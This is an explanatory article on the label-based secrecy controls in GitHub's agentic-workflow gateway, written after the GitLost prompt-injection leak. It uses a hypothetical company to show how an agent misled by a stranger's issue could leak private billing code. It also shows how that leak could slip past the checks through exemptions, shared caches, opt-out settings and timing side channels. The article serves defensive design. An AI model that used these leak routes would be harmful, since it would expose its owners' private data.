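An agent with the empty label can answer the public but can't open the billing code. Giving an agent the tag lets it open the billing code but stops it from posting in acme/site, even to write "thanks, we're looking into it". The secrecy rules still allow public text to move into acme/billing, though the integrity rules may forbid it.

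Choosing a different label for the agent doesn't avoid this. To move data from one repository to another, an agent has to satisfy both rules, so S(source) ⊆ S(a) ⊆ S(destination). Moving data from acme/billing to acme/site would require {b} ⊆ ∅, which is false whatever S(a) is. A system that applied both rules to every read and write would therefore prevent the leak even if an attacker chose all the agent's tool calls.

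The agent's label can be fixed before the run, as in the table, or it can grow as the agent reads. With a growing label, the agent could comment in acme/site and then open acme/billing, but after that it could no longer comment in acme/site. The label must never shrink during a session, because the private text stays in the model's context. GitHub's *MCP Gateway*, the guide to the gateway that Agentic Workflows uses, lists three modes: `strict`, `filter` and `propagate`. The name `propagate` suggests a growing label.

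Each data source has its own guard, which attaches the labels. GitHub's guard, for example, can recognize a merged commit. A separate reference monitor then compares the labels as sets of strings, without interpreting them. GitHub Next considers this simplicity essential, since adding a source such as the project tracker Jira requires a new guard but no change to the monitor. It also means that the monitor can't correct a guard's mistake. If a guard failed to tag a search result from acme/billing, the monitor would treat the result as public.

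### Why write-sink policies did not stop the leak

GitHub had a policy on what agents could write months before GitLost. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March reports that version 0.58.3, released on 15 March, introduced a "write-sink" policy for servers other than GitHub's own. A sink is a place where data leaves the agent, and the policy lists the secrecy tags that a sink accepts. By April, GitHub was describing its gateway policies as a control on private-data leaks.

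By contrast, the GitHub Next post, online by June, acknowledges that the system tracked data from private repositories but did not yet stop that data from reaching unauthorised destinations.

Both descriptions make sense once one looks at how GitHub filled in the list of accepted tags. According to GitHub's documentation of the time, the compiler derived the list from the repositories the agent was allowed to read:

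| Repositories the agent may read | Secrecy tags the sink accepts |
|---|---|
| `all` or `public` | Any |
| `acme/site` and `acme/billing` | `private:acme/site` and `private:acme/billing` |
| `acme/*` | `private:acme` |

In every row, the sink accepts whatever the agent could have read. Suppose Acme's agent may read both repositories and opens acme/billing. The agent now carries the tag `private:acme/billing`, which the sink accepts, so the write goes ahead. GitHub said the derived policy was meant to permit writes to the other servers. If an author left out the repository setting, it defaulted to `all`, and the sink accepted everything.

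The derived policy also considered only the server that the agent handed its text to, but a useful secrecy check has to consider where the text will end up. For example, one of these sinks is the safe-outputs server, which collects the agent's proposed comments. Its list of accepted tags included `private:acme/billing` even if a later job was going to post the comment in acme/site.

GitHub therefore had working labels and a place to compare them, but its automatic settings never produced a refusal.

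### The protections GitHub added by July 2026

By 12 July 2026 GitHub's gateway had two protections against flows from private to public repositories, both on by default.

When the workflow's own repository is public, the gateway forces the agent's permitted repositories to `public`. An agent in acme/site can then read public repositories through GitHub's tools but not the private repository acme/billing, even if the workflow has a token for the whole organisation. GitHub calls this a runtime override, so it should take effect whatever the workflow file permits.

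The other, which GitHub calls sink-visibility enforcement, restricts writing by adding the destination's visibility to the write-sink policy. It is meant to stop private data from leaving through a server whose output is public.

The same day, GitHub merged a setting, `private-to-public-flows`, that lets a workflow's author opt out. According to GitHub's *feat* (2026), the pull request that added the setting, the author can allow all private-to-public flows or exempt only certain servers.

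| Setting in the workflow file | Reading limited to public repositories, in a public workflow repository | Destination check | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | On | Compiles |
| A list of servers | On | Off for the listed servers | Compiles |
| `allow` | Off | Off for all servers | Compiler rejects it |

Strict mode, an option that makes GitHub's compiler refuse certain risky settings, refuses only the blanket form of this one. If Acme requires strict mode, nobody can use this setting to let agents in acme/site read private data again, though they can still exempt a server from the destination check. Whoever runs the gateway can also use an environment variable to turn off the limit on reading, and strict mode's check of the workflow file might not catch that.

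GitHub's Copilot agent wrote the change. In the first version, the blanket setting switched off the limit on reading but not the destination check, contrary to its description. The review caught this, and the repaired version switches off both. The compiler also now rejects an exemption for a server that the workflow doesn't declare, so a misspelt name doesn't go unnoticed.

### Whether GitLost prompted the change

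GitHub merged the opt-out six days after Levi published GitLost, but its description of the change doesn't mention GitLost. GitHub presents the setting as unfinished work, because version 1.15.0 of the gateway's specification had already defined the protections in section 10.9 and the compiler had no way to configure them.

The protections are therefore older than the opt-out, but perhaps not by much. In version 1.14.0 of GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, from May, the chapter on these policies covers only integrity and ends at section 10.7, so GitHub must have written the new rule between then and 12 July. Even if GitHub wrote it before Levi published, that wouldn't settle the matter, because GitHub knew in advance that Noma planned to publish.

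Some evidence suggests that GitHub had the idea earlier. In March, Blockchain News reported that GitHub was planning further safety controls for agentic workflows, including policies based on a repository's visibility. The disclosure may have sped up the work, but GitHub hasn't said so.

The limit on reading would probably have stopped GitLost if it had been turned on, because the gateway now blocks a workflow in a public repository from fetching a private repository's README.

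### Why the limit on reading is the stronger protection

Suppose a stranger's issue in acme/site misleads Acme's agent, and the workflow has a token for the whole organisation. The limit on reading still stops the agent from getting the billing code through GitHub's tools. This removes the second of the three conditions, so it doesn't matter whether the agent could have leaked the code through a comment, a public log or the name of a new label.

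The destination check is harder because it has to cover every way data can get out. The agent can print private text into a public run log without making a tool call. *GitHub Agentic Workflows* excludes side channels and covert channels from the system's threat model. A covert channel is a way of signalling through something that nobody intended for communication. For example, an agent that has read the billing notes could finish quickly if a certain company is a customer and slowly if it isn't. Anyone watching the public run would learn the answer, even though the agent wrote nothing. Copying a file this way would be slow, but a single yes or no can matter to a competitor.

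The limit on reading, like a session lock, covers only requests that reach the gateway, so it doesn't protect a copy of acme/billing that is already on the machine. The gateway can run as a proxy for GitHub's command-line program. The proxy recognises about 50 REST and 15 GraphQL request patterns and applies the same label checks. Acme would need to confirm that the proxy refuses any request for private data that doesn't match one of these patterns.

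Private data can also come from outside GitHub. Suppose Acme connects its customer database to the workflow in acme/site through an MCP server. Restricting GitHub's tools to public repositories does not protect the database. In GitHub's scheme, each server has either a reading policy or a write-sink policy, and the compiler gave every non-GitHub server a write-sink policy, which treats it as write-only. But a database server also returns data, and without a guard for that database, nothing gives the customer records a secrecy tag. GitHub Next plans to extend the controls to sources such as Slack and Jira, so that an agent that has read a private channel cannot post its contents in a public issue. Until a source has a guard, Acme should keep it out of workflows that answer the public.

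### Exempting a server

A team may have a good reason to publish some private data. For example, Acme might want an agent to read acme/billing and, whenever a price changes, post a short notice on a public status page through a custom server called `notices`.

If Acme runs this workflow in acme/site, exempting `notices` won't be enough, because the exemption lifts only the destination check. The agent still can't read acme/billing because acme/site is public. A workflow author who discovers this may set `allow`, which restores both reading and writing. If the same session also includes a stranger's issue, Acme would have recreated the setup that GitLost exploited.

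If Acme runs the workflow in acme/billing instead, the limit on reading doesn't apply because that repository is private. Of GitHub's two protections, only the destination check is left, and the exemption removes it for `notices`. An attacker who could get text into the session could then publish any billing code the server would accept. The list form of the exemption is a careful choice in a public repository, but in a private one it can leave neither protection in place.

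The exemption also applies to everything the agent sends to that server. Acme wants to release one price, but the setting would also let a customer's name through. A safer design would have an ordinary program, rather than the agent, read the price from a fixed place in acme/billing, check that it is a number and publish it.

A workflow in acme/billing can also use safe outputs to post a comment in acme/site if its author permits that repository as a target. The agent hands the comment to the safe-outputs server, and a later job delivers it. GitHub's guide to the gateway does not explain whether the check uses the visibility of the workflow's repository, which is private, or of the receiving repository, which is public. The check would stop the leak only if it used the receiving repository's visibility. Acme can find out which it uses by putting a made-up value in a private test repository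 and asking an agent to post it in a public one. The gateway also has a page showing each agent's current labels, so a tester can see whether reading the private repository added a tag. GitHub doesn't require a password for that page and warns operators to keep it on a trusted network.

### Private repositories with outside readers

The web design agency's employees can read the private repository acme/partners but not acme/billing, while everyone who can read acme/ops can also read acme/billing. Suppose an agent has read acme/billing and now wants to write to one of Acme's other repositories. The result depends on how finely the system distinguishes private sources:

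| Destination | One tag per private repository | One tag for all of Acme | Only public or private |
|---|---|---|---|
| acme/site | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| acme/partners | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| acme/ops | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

Acme wants the agent to be able to write to acme/ops but not to acme/partners, and none of the three columns gives that result. If each repository has its own tag, acme/ops lacks the billing tag, so the write rule blocks a harmless note between colleagues. If the whole organisation shares one tag, as with the pattern `acme/*` in GitHub's write-sink policies, the rule allows the note but also lets billing code reach the agency. Checking only whether the destination is public has the same result.

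Labels based on who can read each repository would give the right result in all three cases. The agent could move data from one repository to another only if everyone who can read the destination can also read the source. This rule allows the write to acme/ops and blocks the one to acme/partners. The gateway would need an up-to-date list of each repository's readers, and someone would have to decide what happens when a person joins or leaves a team during a run.

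GitHub's July protections cover public destinations, so they offer little help with acme/partners. The limit on reading doesn't apply to a workflow there either, because the repository is private. Acme still has to rely on a narrow token or `allowed-repos: current` for that workflow.

### Data passed between runs

A secrecy label protects data only while it stays attached. Many agents save notes for their next run, and if the notes lose their label between runs, the next agent can publish them while appearing to have read nothing secret.

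A workflow in acme/ops might have permission to read the private repository acme/billing and post in the public repository acme/site. On Monday, the agent reads the billing code to investigate a fault and saves notes in the workflow's cache. The destination check stops it from posting publicly. On Tuesday, a new run starts with an empty label and reads a stranger's issue and Monday's notes, but opens no private repository. Unless reading the notes adds the billing tag to the label, the agent can now post them in acme/site.

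GitHub has dealt with the same problem for integrity. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* of 30 March 2026, version 0.64.3 gives the `merged`, `approved`, `unapproved` and `none` levels separate cache branches. A run at the `unapproved` level can no longer read what a run at the `merged` level saved. If the author changes the policy on what the agent may read, GitHub discards the old entries.

Discarding cache entries also helps with secrecy when Acme narrows a workflow from all repositories to public ones, because notes from the earlier runs don't carry over. But Monday's and Tuesday's runs have the same policy and integrity level, so they share a branch. GitHub describes the branches as a separation by trust and doesn't mention secrecy. For a workflow that can read private code and write in public, Acme would do best to go without a cache.

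In GitHub's own repository for Agentic Workflows, test agents store context for later runs in a comment on the pull request they are working on. If the repository is public, anyone can read that comment, so any private data in it leaks as soon as the agent posts it.

### Repositories that become public later

Data that an agent safely wrote to a private repository can be exposed if the repository later becomes public. The agent's drafts in acme/ops, for example, may be full of billing code. If Acme makes acme/ops public a year later, strangers can read the old issues and the logs of past runs. The gateway can't prevent this because it checks only agents' tool calls, and no agent makes a call when Acme changes the setting. The safest course is to leave acme/ops private and copy the files worth publishing into a new repository, without the issues or the history.

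GitHub's limit on reading should adjust for later runs. The gateway applies it when a run starts in a public repository, so a workflow in the newly public acme/ops would lose access to acme/billing without anyone editing the file. A team might notice only that the agent had stopped working, and then restore the access with `allow`. The write-sink lists that GitHub derived in the spring were less adaptable because the compiler fixed them before the run.

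### What the rule costs in usefulness

Labels depend on what the agent has read, not on how it uses that information, so the rule blocks many harmless writes. For example, a customer asks in acme/site whether Acme accepts payment in euros, and the agent finds the answer, "yes", in acme/billing. The write rule blocks that one-word answer just as it would block the whole file, because the program can't measure how much the answer reveals.

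The more repositories an agent reads, the fewer it can write to. If each repository has its own tag, an agent that has read both acme/billing and acme/ops carries two tags and can't write to either repository, because neither carries both. Coding agents tend to read widely at the start of a task, so they could end up with no repository they can write their work to.

GitHub Next mentions FIDES, a Microsoft research project, as a similar approach to agent security. FIDES tries to recover some of the lost usefulness by keeping data from the model until the model needs it. It can store a tool's result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. At Acme, an agent could fetch a file from acme/billing and pass it to another private location without reading it. The file keeps its tag, but the agent doesn't acquire one, so it can still answer an unrelated question in acme/site. If the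 agent tried to put the file itself in a public comment, the check would block it. This helps with tasks that only move private data, but not with the customer's question about euros, where the public answer depends on the private file.

Somebody has to decide that the answer to that question may go out. In information-flow control this is called declassification, which means that a trusted person or program removes a tag from a particular piece of data. GitHub's exemptions are a blunt form of it, since they release everything that goes through a server. Acme could declassify one answer at a time. The agent would write drafts in acme/billing, where the write rule allows them, and an employee would check and post them.
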